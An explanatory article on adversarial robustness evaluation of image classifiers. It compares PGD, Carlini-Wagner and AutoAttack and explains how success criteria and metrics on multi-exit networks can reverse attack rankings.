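# Why attack strength can reverse between single-output and multi-exit networks: PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack compared

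## Adversarial evaluation and networks with several exits

Adversarial evaluation measures how well an image classifier withstands deliberate manipulation. A tester runs an attack algorithm that makes small changes to test images, then counts the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Among the standard algorithms, AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack usually leave fewer correct labels than projected gradient descent (PGD). Published tables, including one in *NEO-KD* (2023), show the opposite order on networks that give a prediction at several depths, where the attack that is usually strongest can be the weakest.

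### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, defines the term for an image x that the classifier labels correctly. A changed image x′ is adversarial if the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong class, x′ lies within a distance ε of x, and x′ is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

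The distance ε is the perturbation budget. Most work measures it with the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the results in this field, consists of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 values. The usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which equals eight of the whole steps from 0 to 255 in which digital images store brightness. The norm limits only the size of each change, so the attacker may move all 3,072 values up or down by up to eight steps. For example, a value of 0.500 can end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531.

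Researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should stay the same, meaning that a person would still see a cat in an altered picture of one. The usual budget for the larger images of the ImageNet dataset is 4/255. The CIFAR budget has hardly changed in years, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a November 2026 paper on training robust models with less compute, still tests at 8/255 with AutoAttack. Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues defend it in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), arguing that a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

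To find an adversarial example, an attacker needs a quantity to push on. A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class and answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function turns the logits s into probabilities that sum to one, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p of the correct class c:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),  loss = −log p_c

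Suppose three classes have logits 3, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. Its probability is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If a perturbation shifts the logits to 1.5, 2 and 0, the probability falls to 0.35, the loss rises to 1.05 and the answer is wrong. The margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others, falls from 2 to −0.5. The answer is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The loss is only a proxy for the margin, since an attack can raise the loss considerably without changing the answer.

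Testers normally assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's structure, all its parameters and how any defence works. Carlini and colleagues trace this assumption to Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Knowing the parameters, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and most of AutoAttack follow such gradients.

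### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended models, notes that the computation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion cases, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

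Testers attack the network and report the accuracy that remains. Each adversarial example they find proves a failure, but an image that survives may still be vulnerable to a perturbation the attack missed. The reported accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

If a classifier labels 8,700 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 3,000 of these, the measured robust accuracy is 57%. If a second attack finds them for 3,700, the measured figure is 50%. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 50%, and a paper that ran only the first attack would have overstated it by at least seven points. Combining the results can lower this bound further if the two attacks succeed on different images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends running many attacks and taking the best one for each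 image, rather than the best one overall. Certified methods prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a given answer, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, often far below the true value.

Published evaluations have overstated robustness, sometimes by a wide margin. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

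If PGD leaves lower accuracy than AutoAttack on the same model, with the same budget and the same way of counting, then the PGD figure is the better estimate of robust accuracy and the AutoAttack figure is too high. The model's higher accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't help a defender, because PGD has found perturbations that break the model. The remaining questions are why AutoAttack, usually the better search, missed them, and whether the two figures measure the same thing.

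Most of the models in such comparisons have gone through adversarial training, the defence that has held up best. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then updates its parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing framework, credits Madry and colleagues with the formulation as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over training images of [ max over allowed x′ of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

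Here θ stands for the parameters and y for the correct label. Developers again cannot compute the inner maximum exactly, so they approximate it, usually with a short run of PGD. *NEO-KD* uses 7 steps in training and 50 in its main tests.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255 and found a mean accuracy of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on clean images. A robust accuracy near 50% on CIFAR-10 is thus normal for a defended model, and differences of a few points between attacks can change a ranking.

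### How a multi-exit network is built

An ordinary deep network sends every image through all its layers and makes one prediction at the end. A multi-exit network has its layers divided into consecutive blocks, with a small classifier after each block. Each classifier is an exit with its own logits and prediction. Exit 1 uses block 1, exit 2 uses blocks 1 and 2, and so on. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, describe a multi-exit network as a set of single-exit networks that share part of their parameters.

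Networks have several exits to save computation. A horse photographed from the side needs less processing than one photographed from an odd angle. If an early exit can classify the side view, the later blocks don't need to run. One trained network can also run on devices of very different speeds.

The standard example is MSDNet, the Multi-Scale Dense Network, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*. They found that adding classifiers to an existing network works badly for two reasons. Early exits are inaccurate because early layers detect fine detail such as edges and lack the coarse features that describe a whole image. Training an early exit also shapes the first layers to suit that exit rather than later ones; in a ResNet, a common type of deep network, adding one cut the final classifier's accuracy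 by up to 7%. MSDNet computes features at several scales from the first layer on, and every exit uses the coarsest. It also connects each layer directly to all later ones, so information that one exit doesn't use can still reach the next.

Huang and colleagues trained all the exits together by minimising a weighted sum of their cross-entropy losses, and found that equal weights worked well. On ImageNet, using an average of 1.7 billion arithmetic operations per image, MSDNet reached about 75% accuracy, about six points higher than a ResNet with the same amount of computation.

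*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) describes joint training of this kind as the most common choice. In joint training, every exit influences the weights of the shared blocks. The alternative is to train the main network first, freeze it and then fit the exits. For an MSDNet limited to a quarter of its full computation on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the paper reports 65.93% accuracy with joint training and 56.74% with separate training.

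Because the exits share blocks, a perturbation that disturbs block 1 also disturbs the input to everything after it. *NEO-KD* starts from the observation that an adversarial example made for one exit often harms the others too. The harm is uneven across exits, and adversarial training has to account for that. In *Triple Wins*, an early study of attacks on such networks, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a small three-exit network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they attacked its first exit, the network kept 60.50% accuracy after training against attacks on the last exit only, and 98.69% after training against attacks on the mean loss of all three exits.

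### From several predictions to one answer

A multi-exit network produces several predictions, but a deployed system needs only one. The inference rule determines how the system obtains it, and four such rules are in use.

With a fixed exit, every image leaves the network at the same point. Researchers usually call this the "anytime" setting, because it represents a device that may have to answer at any moment and returns the prediction of the last exit it has reached. They measure accuracy on the whole test set separately for each exit.

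With a confidence threshold, the exit used depends on the image. The system runs block 1 and checks the first exit's confidence. If this exceeds the threshold, the system answers and stops; otherwise it runs the next block and checks again. The last exit classifies any image that no earlier exit answered. This is "budgeted" or "dynamic" inference. Huang and colleagues use the highest softmax probability as the confidence, while Hu and colleagues use the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when one class dominates.

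The thresholds come from images held out from training. *NEO-KD* gives the example of a three-exit network that should release 2,000, 500 and 500 of 3,000 such images at exits 1, 2 and 3. The developer sorts all 3,000 by confidence at exit 1 and sets the first threshold at the 2,000th highest value, then sorts the remaining 1,000 by confidence at exit 2 and sets the second threshold at the 500th highest.

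A random rule picks the exit at random, with probabilities fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues study it as a defence because even an attacker who knows the probabilities does not know which exit will be used. The rule loses some of the speed gained by exiting early. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) tested randomised exits as a way to hide from a cloud provider how hard each input was, and found that more randomness increased privacy but reduced the speed-up. Randomness also complicates measurement, since the same image can pass on one run and fail on the next. This is partly why RobustBench accepts only deterministic models.

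The last rule averages the logits of several exits and picks the class with the highest mean. The network has to run every block up to the deepest of those exits, so it saves little or no computation on easy images.

The choice of rule can decide whether an attack has worked at all. Suppose that an attacker has perturbed a photograph of a cat, and that a network with three exits and three classes produces these (invented) logits:

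| Exit | Cat | Dog | Frog | Prediction | Confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | dog | 0.51 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | cat | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | dog | 0.61 | −0.7 |
| Mean of logits | 1.6 | 1.37 | 0.1 | cat | 0.50 | 0.23 |

A system fixed at exit 1 or exit 3 answers "dog", and the attack has succeeded. Fixed at exit 2, it answers "cat".

With a confidence threshold of 0.75 at both early exits, the first exit's score of 0.51 is too low, so the image continues to the second exit. That exit reaches 0.80, so the system outputs "cat" and block 3 never runs. At a threshold of 0.50, the system stops at exit 1 and outputs "dog". At 0.85, neither early exit reaches the threshold, so the system uses exit 3, which also outputs "dog".

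A rule that picks one of the three exits uniformly at random is right one time in three. Averaging the exits gives "cat" because the second exit's large positive margin outweighs the small negative margins of the other two.

Published evaluations also use other variants. In its budgeted tests, *NEO-KD* averages the selected exit's output with those of all earlier exits, so at the threshold of 0.85 this image would reach exit 3 and still be classified as a cat. For its anytime tests, the paper reports the accuracy of each exit and the mean of those accuracies. That mean differs from the accuracy of averaged exits, because this image counts as one third correct in the mean, while a system that averaged its logits would have classified it correctly.

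## How the three attacks work, and why AutoAttack usually wins on one output

PGD limits how much an image can change and raises the loss as far as it can within that limit, while the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. AutoAttack runs four attacks that between them use both approaches, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

### Projected gradient descent

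PGD is a general method for optimising a function under a constraint. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual way to train and test robust classifiers. The attack has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the image, within the budget ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to every value in the image.
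3. Raise each value by a fixed step α if its gradient is positive, and lower it by α if its gradient is negative.
4. Project the result back into the budget. For the L-infinity norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and returns the last image. With Π for the projection, one repetition is:

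xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xᵗ, y)) )

PGD's update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the full step, however weakly it affects the loss. For example, suppose a value is originally 0.500, the budget is 8/255 (about 0.031) and the step is 2/255 (about 0.008). The value can then rise to at most 0.531. If the random start puts it at 0.518 and its gradient is positive, the next step moves it to 0.526. Another step would move it to 0.534, so the projection brings it back to 0.531, where it stays until its gradient changes sign.

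More steps make PGD stronger, up to a point. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. A single large step (the fast gradient sign method) reduced accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD reduced it to 50.0%, and twenty reduced it to 45.8%. Repeating PGD from new random starts and keeping any success also strengthens the attack. On MNIST, one run of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy, while twenty runs of 100 steps left 89.3%.

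Basic PGD doesn't check whether it has fooled the classifier, so it runs the same number of steps on every image and keeps trying to raise the loss after the classifier is already wrong. It also doesn't keep track of the highest-loss image it has found, so the image it returns can have a lower loss than an earlier one.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss than PGD does. They had run PGD on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points per image. The runs ended at different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. However, all the runs used the same loss function and the same way of choosing steps, so they could all have fallen short for the same reason.

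### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem around. Their main attack has no budget. It minimises a sum of two terms:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distance, meaning the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The second measures how far the classifier still is from making a mistake. The original attack aims at a chosen wrong class. In the simpler form that accepts any wrong class, f is the margin with a floor under it:

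f(x′) = max( s_y − max over i ≠ y of s_i, −κ )

The constant κ, called the confidence parameter, sets the lowest value f can take. With κ = 0, the value Carlini and Wagner used, f is positive while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong. After that, only the distance term matters, and the optimiser moves the image back towards the original until it is just across the decision boundary. With a higher κ, f keeps falling until the wrong class leads by κ. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.5 and the best wrong class has a logit of 2, so the margin is −0.5. At κ = 0, f can't fall any further, but at κ = 5 the attack would keep pushing until the wrong class led by 5.

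The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the term for staying close to the original dominates and the image barely changes. If c is too large, the term for causing an error dominates and the image changes more than necessary. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger changes. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works. When comparing designs, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each. To keep pixel values valid, they optimised a new variable w and set x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1.

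Carlini and Wagner chose the margin after testing seven candidates for the objective f. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had used most, did worst, with perturbations about three times as large as those from the best candidate. Its gradient averaged about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to get the attack moving was therefore around a million times too large by the time the attack reached the boundary.

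The Carlini-Wagner attack has a separate version for the L-infinity norm. It penalises every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by a tenth each time it keeps all changes below that threshold. Swapping the norms without this penalty fails because the L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change, so its gradient acts on one value at a time and the optimiser swings back and forth between values.

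The attack produces a distance for each image. To get a robust accuracy, a tester has to count the images for which the attack found a small enough change. This works badly if the attack minimises one norm and the limit on changes uses another. Changing a single value by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 0.1 but exceeds an L-infinity limit of 8/255 by a factor of more than three. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within that limit but gives an L2 distance of 1.74. Minimising L2 distance therefore favours the first kind of change.

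### Two attacks under one name

Many papers that report results for "CW" ran PGD with a different loss. They kept the random start, signed steps and projection, and replaced cross-entropy with the negative of the margin, usually called the CW loss:

CW loss = −s_y + max over i ≠ y of s_i

Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017 and labelled the result "CW". Papers still commonly use the name both for an attack under an L-infinity limit and for the L2 attack that looks for minimal changes. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the first as C&W, next to PGD and AutoAttack, while *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses CW for the second.

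Even the L2 attack has weaker versions. In Torchattacks, a widely used code library, the attack named CW runs 50 steps per image with c fixed at 1, compared with 200,000 steps in Carlini and Wagner's design tests. It omits the search over c because, according to the documentation, the search takes too long. Without it, the attack can return an image that is close to the original but still correctly classified. High accuracy under this version may therefore reflect the value of c rather than the strength of the defence.

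Croce and Hein ran PGD with cross-entropy and with the CW loss, keeping everything else the same, on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Each attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The best PGD setting left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the CW loss. Much of that gap comes from a few models whose accuracy fell much further with the CW loss. On one model, the lowest accuracy from PGD was 85.67% with cross-entropy and 0.47% with the CW loss.

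Most models in the study showed much smaller differences. Its tables cover 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, with six versions of PGD for each loss. Comparing the best version for each loss, the CW loss left lower accuracy on 16 models and cross-entropy on nine. Cross-entropy's lead was about one point at most. So PGD can beat "CW" by a point on an ordinary single-output model without any special cause, but a 20-point lead needs an explanation.

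### The four attacks inside AutoAttack

Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack in response to PGD's failures. They wanted a test that nobody had to tune for each new defence, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. The standard version runs APGD-CE, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, targeted FAB and Square Attack.

APGD, or Auto-PGD, keeps PGD's signed gradient and projection but chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to carry a value from one edge of the budget to the other. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement, which is known as momentum. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, then:

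xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 · (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss hasn't improved since the previous checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early, long intervals let the attack explore the whole budget, and the later ones refine the best result. As published, the algorithm returns the point with the highest loss, not the last one.

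APGD-CE applies this search to cross-entropy, in a single run. The other APGD attack uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed for the purpose, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as s₍₁₎, s₍₂₎, s₍₃₎ and so on, the loss is:

DLR = −( s_y − max over i ≠ y of s_i ) / ( s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits. For logits of 3, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −2/3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss at −2/3, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either. Neither operation changes the classifier's predictions, so neither should affect a good attack. The CW loss is also unaffected by added constants, but it grows with the scale. Across the models Croce and Hein tested, it did up to 21% worse than DLR on a single model and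 never more than 5% better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes towards one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = −( s_y − s_t ) / ( s₍₁₎ − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2 )

The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class. Targeting often makes a large difference. On a model from a 2020 paper on adversarial interpolation training, untargeted DLR with five restarts left 49.40% accuracy, while the targeted version left 37.54%. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack did better on 35 of 36 models. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, and it may not be able to reach that class within the budget.

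FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, but without a constant c to tune. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, built it on geometry. At the current image, the attack treats the classifier as if it were linear, so that the boundary between the correct class y and a wrong class l becomes a flat surface. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance to that surface is:

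|s_l − s_y| / ‖∇s_l − ∇s_y‖₁

The attack picks the nearest such surface and projects both the current image and the original onto it. It then moves to a mixture of the two projections, going slightly past the surface to cross the real, curved boundary. Including the original's projection keeps the search close to the original image. Whenever the new image is misclassified, the attack moves it a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there to look for a closer example. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect the search because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the distance formula by the same factor. AutoAttack's version, like its DLR attack, targets nine wrong classes in turn.

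Square Attack uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for an attacker who can see only the scores a model gives each class. It starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, each one pixel wide, that shift every colour value by +ε or −ε. It then picks a random square, shifts each colour channel in it to one edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the margin falls. It stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. In AutoAttack it can query the model up to 5,000 times per image, and on CIFAR-10 the squares shrink from 29 pixels across to 4 over those queries.

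Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four because it has less access to the model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) found this order again on its own models. Results labelled "AutoAttack" do not always come from the standard version. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was ineffective against the models tested. To save time, the paper also cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

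### Why the combination cannot lose to its own parts

AutoAttack combines its attacks image by image. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. If S₁ to S₄ are the sets of images that survive each attack, the images that survive AutoAttack are those in all four sets, and there cannot be more of these than there are in the smallest set:

|S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ ∩ S₄| ≤ min( |S₁|, |S₂|, |S₃|, |S₄| )

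On the publicly available CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, the four attacks run separately reduced accuracy to 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. Together they reduced it to 44.04%. The targeted DLR attack was the strongest on its own, but the others broke 24 test images, out of 10,000, that it missed.

This is a fact about sets, so it holds for any model, including one with several exits. It requires all the figures to come from the same runs on the same images, with the same budget and success criterion. If AutoAttack's result is higher than that of one of its own components, one of these must have differed. The guarantee also covers only the criterion that the attack's code uses to count successes, so AutoAttack can do worse when a table reports a different metric.

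The guarantee does not cover plain PGD, which is not one of AutoAttack's four attacks. APGD-CE, a close relative that is one of the four, is usually the better search. With equal numbers of steps and restarts, it beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models when both used cross-entropy. One exception was the adversarial interpolation model, where PGD with a fixed step of 2ε left 62.52% accuracy and APGD-CE left 69.36%. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like this one distort the loss so badly that small steps are useless, and that very large steps work better because they amount to an informed random search. AutoAttack as a whole left 36.45% accuracy on that model, 26 points less than PGD.

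A determined tester can also beat the full AutoAttack. In the paper, this happened on only one of 49 deterministic models. A PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each reduced accuracy to 52.81%, compared with 52.84% for AutoAttack, a difference of three images. The PGD variant used up to 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks used about 1,900. The official results table, which includes later models, adds lower figures from only one other team, Gowal and colleagues, who reported them in 2020 for four CIFAR-10 models. Their results were at most 0.06 percentage points below AutoAttack's.

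Other attacks have since beaten AutoAttack more regularly. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* tested nearly 50 models and obtained lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of them, with about a tenth of the iterations. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines attacks that search for the smallest successful change to the input, and these combinations match or exceed AutoAttack on most of the defences covered. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

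### How the older PGD figures fell

When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, most papers on new defences relied on PGD or weaker versions of it. Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 defences show how the reported accuracies changed under AutoAttack. The defences are standard adversarial training, adversarial interpolation, control of the network's level sets, an activation function called k-winners-take-all, and a replacement training loss used without adversarial training. All numbers are accuracies in per cent.

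| Defence | Clean | Reported | APGD-CE | Targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Level-set control | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
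| Replacement loss | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The robust accuracy of the model from Mądry and colleagues fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein also ran plain PGD on it with 100 steps, five restarts and a well-chosen step size, which reduced accuracy to 44.83%. More than two of the three points therefore came from running PGD more thoroughly, and AutoAttack's better algorithms added the other 0.79. On a standard adversarially trained model, a careful PGD test gives nearly the same result as AutoAttack.

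Careless tests are weak partly because they use a fixed step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at several fixed sizes and found that the loss soon stopped rising, at a lower level than APGD reached. Extra steps don't help a search that has stalled, so a paper can report a large number of steps and still have run a weak attack. This also answers the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues. Their many runs ended at similar losses, but a different way of choosing steps can reach higher ones. The best step size also varied from model to model, so settings copied from an earlier paper may not suit a new model.

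On average, though, the step size mattered less than the loss. Replacing PGD's best setting with APGD lowered the average accuracy across the 43 models from 54.84% to 54.00% when both used cross-entropy. Changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it further, to 48.53%.

Cross-entropy fails when a model is extremely confident. Its gradient is a sum of terms, each multiplied either by the probability of a wrong class or by one minus the probability of the correct class:

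∇ₓ loss = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓ s_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇ₓ sᵢ

When p_y is close to 1, all these factors are close to 0. With logits of 300, 100 and 0, the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Most networks compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything that small, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so is its sign, and PGD doesn't change the image. The classifier is no more robust than it was with logits of 3, 1 and 0, because multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change its answer for any image.

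Carlini and Wagner had seen this in defensive distillation, a training method that made the logits about 100 times larger and appeared to stop existing attacks. In the table, level-set control shows the same effect. APGD-CE left 79.67% accuracy, barely below the clean accuracy, while targeted DLR left 41.16%. When Croce and Hein divided this model's logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD, the gradients returned and the attack gave a far more accurate result. The gap between the two losses is even larger for the model with the replacement loss, which kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and none under targeted DLR.

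The k-winners-take-all model defeats attacks differently, because its output jumps as the input changes and gradients poorly predict the effect of a slightly larger change. FAB, which depends on a linear approximation, failed on every image. Square Attack, usually the weakest, left 20.44% accuracy. Even that figure overstated the model's robustness. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square Attack alone left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

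These failures are the main argument for running different kinds of attack. Across the study, APGD-CE fell as much as 89 points behind the best attack on the same model, Square Attack as much as 70, and FAB as much as 59. Targeted DLR was the most reliable and never fell more than 12 points behind. PGD with several restarts repeats one kind of search, so its restarts tend to fail on the same models, while AutoAttack fails only when all four of its fairly different searches fail.

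The attacks also differ in how far past the decision boundary they push an image. PGD keeps raising the loss and often ends far beyond the boundary. FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 look for the closest point beyond it, and Square Attack stops as soon as the image is misclassified. With one fixed output, this distance doesn't affect robust accuracy, because every misclassification counts the same. It matters when the output can vary, and Croce and Hein warn that FAB is unsuitable for classifiers with a random component because a slight change in the classifier can undo an error so close to the boundary. On one such classifier at 8/255, accuracy was 63.07% under FAB and 11.69% under APGD-CE.

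## Deciding what counts as success when a model has several outputs

A classifier with one output fails only when its prediction is wrong. An attack raises the loss on that prediction and succeeds if the prediction becomes wrong, and the reported metric is how often the prediction stays right. Testers rarely need to distinguish the loss target, the success criterion and the metric, because all three concern the same output.

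With several exits, the tester has to choose the loss, the success criterion and the metric separately. For example, the loss might be the mean over all exits, while the code counts a success only when every exit is wrong and the table lists the accuracy of each exit. *NEO-KD* uses this combination for its versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. Before comparing two attacks on a multi-exit network, a reader should check that they use the same success criterion, metric and budget.

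### Four success criteria

Let cᵢ(x′) be 1 if exit i classifies the perturbed image x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let D(x′) be the answer that the deployed system gives after applying its inference rule. An attack's code can then use any of four criteria:

| Success criterion | Condition | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any exit fooled | cᵢ(x′) = 0 for at least one exit i | R_any |
| All exits fooled | cᵢ(x′) = 0 for every exit i | R_all |
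| Named exit k fooled | c_k(x′) = 0 | R_k |
| Deployed answer wrong | D(x′) ≠ y | R_dep |

Each robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the attack does not meet the criterion. Fooling any one exit is the easiest goal, so R_any is the lowest figure. An image that fools all exits also fools exit k, and an image that fools exit k fools at least one exit. For a given set of perturbed images and every exit k, therefore:

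R_any ≤ R_k ≤ R_all

Many tables instead report the mean of the exits' accuracies. For a network with L exits:

R_mean = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_L) / L

R_mean also lies between R_any and R_all, but it gives partial credit for an image, whereas the four criteria each give a yes or no.

R_dep lies between R_any and R_all whenever the system returns one exit's answer. Averaging the exits' logits can push R_dep above the upper limit. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, exit 1 gives logits of 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog, while exit 2 gives 2, 0 and 3. Both exits are wrong, but they favour different wrong classes, so the mean logits are 2, 1.5 and 1.5 and the system correctly answers "cat".

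Requiring every output to give the same wrong answer rules out such cases, because if every exit scores "dog" above "cat", their average does too. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies this stricter criterion to groups of separate models. The paper also leaves out images that any of the models misclassified before the attack, so its success rates don't convert directly into accuracies on a whole test set.

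All these inequalities compare criteria on the same perturbed images. If a tester runs a separate attack for each criterion, one attack may search more effectively than another, and the measured figures can then violate the inequalities.

### One set of images, five scores

Suppose that an attack has perturbed five images, and that a three-exit network with confidence thresholds classifies them as follows:

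| Image | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit that answers | Deployed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | 1 | right |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | 1 | right |
| C | wrong | right | wrong | 2 | right |
| D | right | wrong | right | 2 | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | wrong |

Only image A fools no exit, so R_any is 20%. Exit 3 is right on A and D, so R₃ is 40%. The deployed system is right on A, B and C, so R_dep is 60%. Only image E fools all the exits, so R_all is 80%. The three exits' accuracies are 60%, 40% and 40%, so R_mean is 46.7%.

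The result can change further when the attack's success criterion doesn't match the metric. Suppose that every exit classifies the five original images correctly, and that the attack's code returns a perturbed image only if all exits misclassify it, and otherwise returns the original. The attack then returns a perturbed version of E and the originals of A to D. R_all is still 80%, but R_mean rises from 46.7% to 80% because all twelve predictions for A to D are now correct. The network is no more robust than before. R_mean rose because the attack discarded perturbations that had made five of those twelve predictions wrong.

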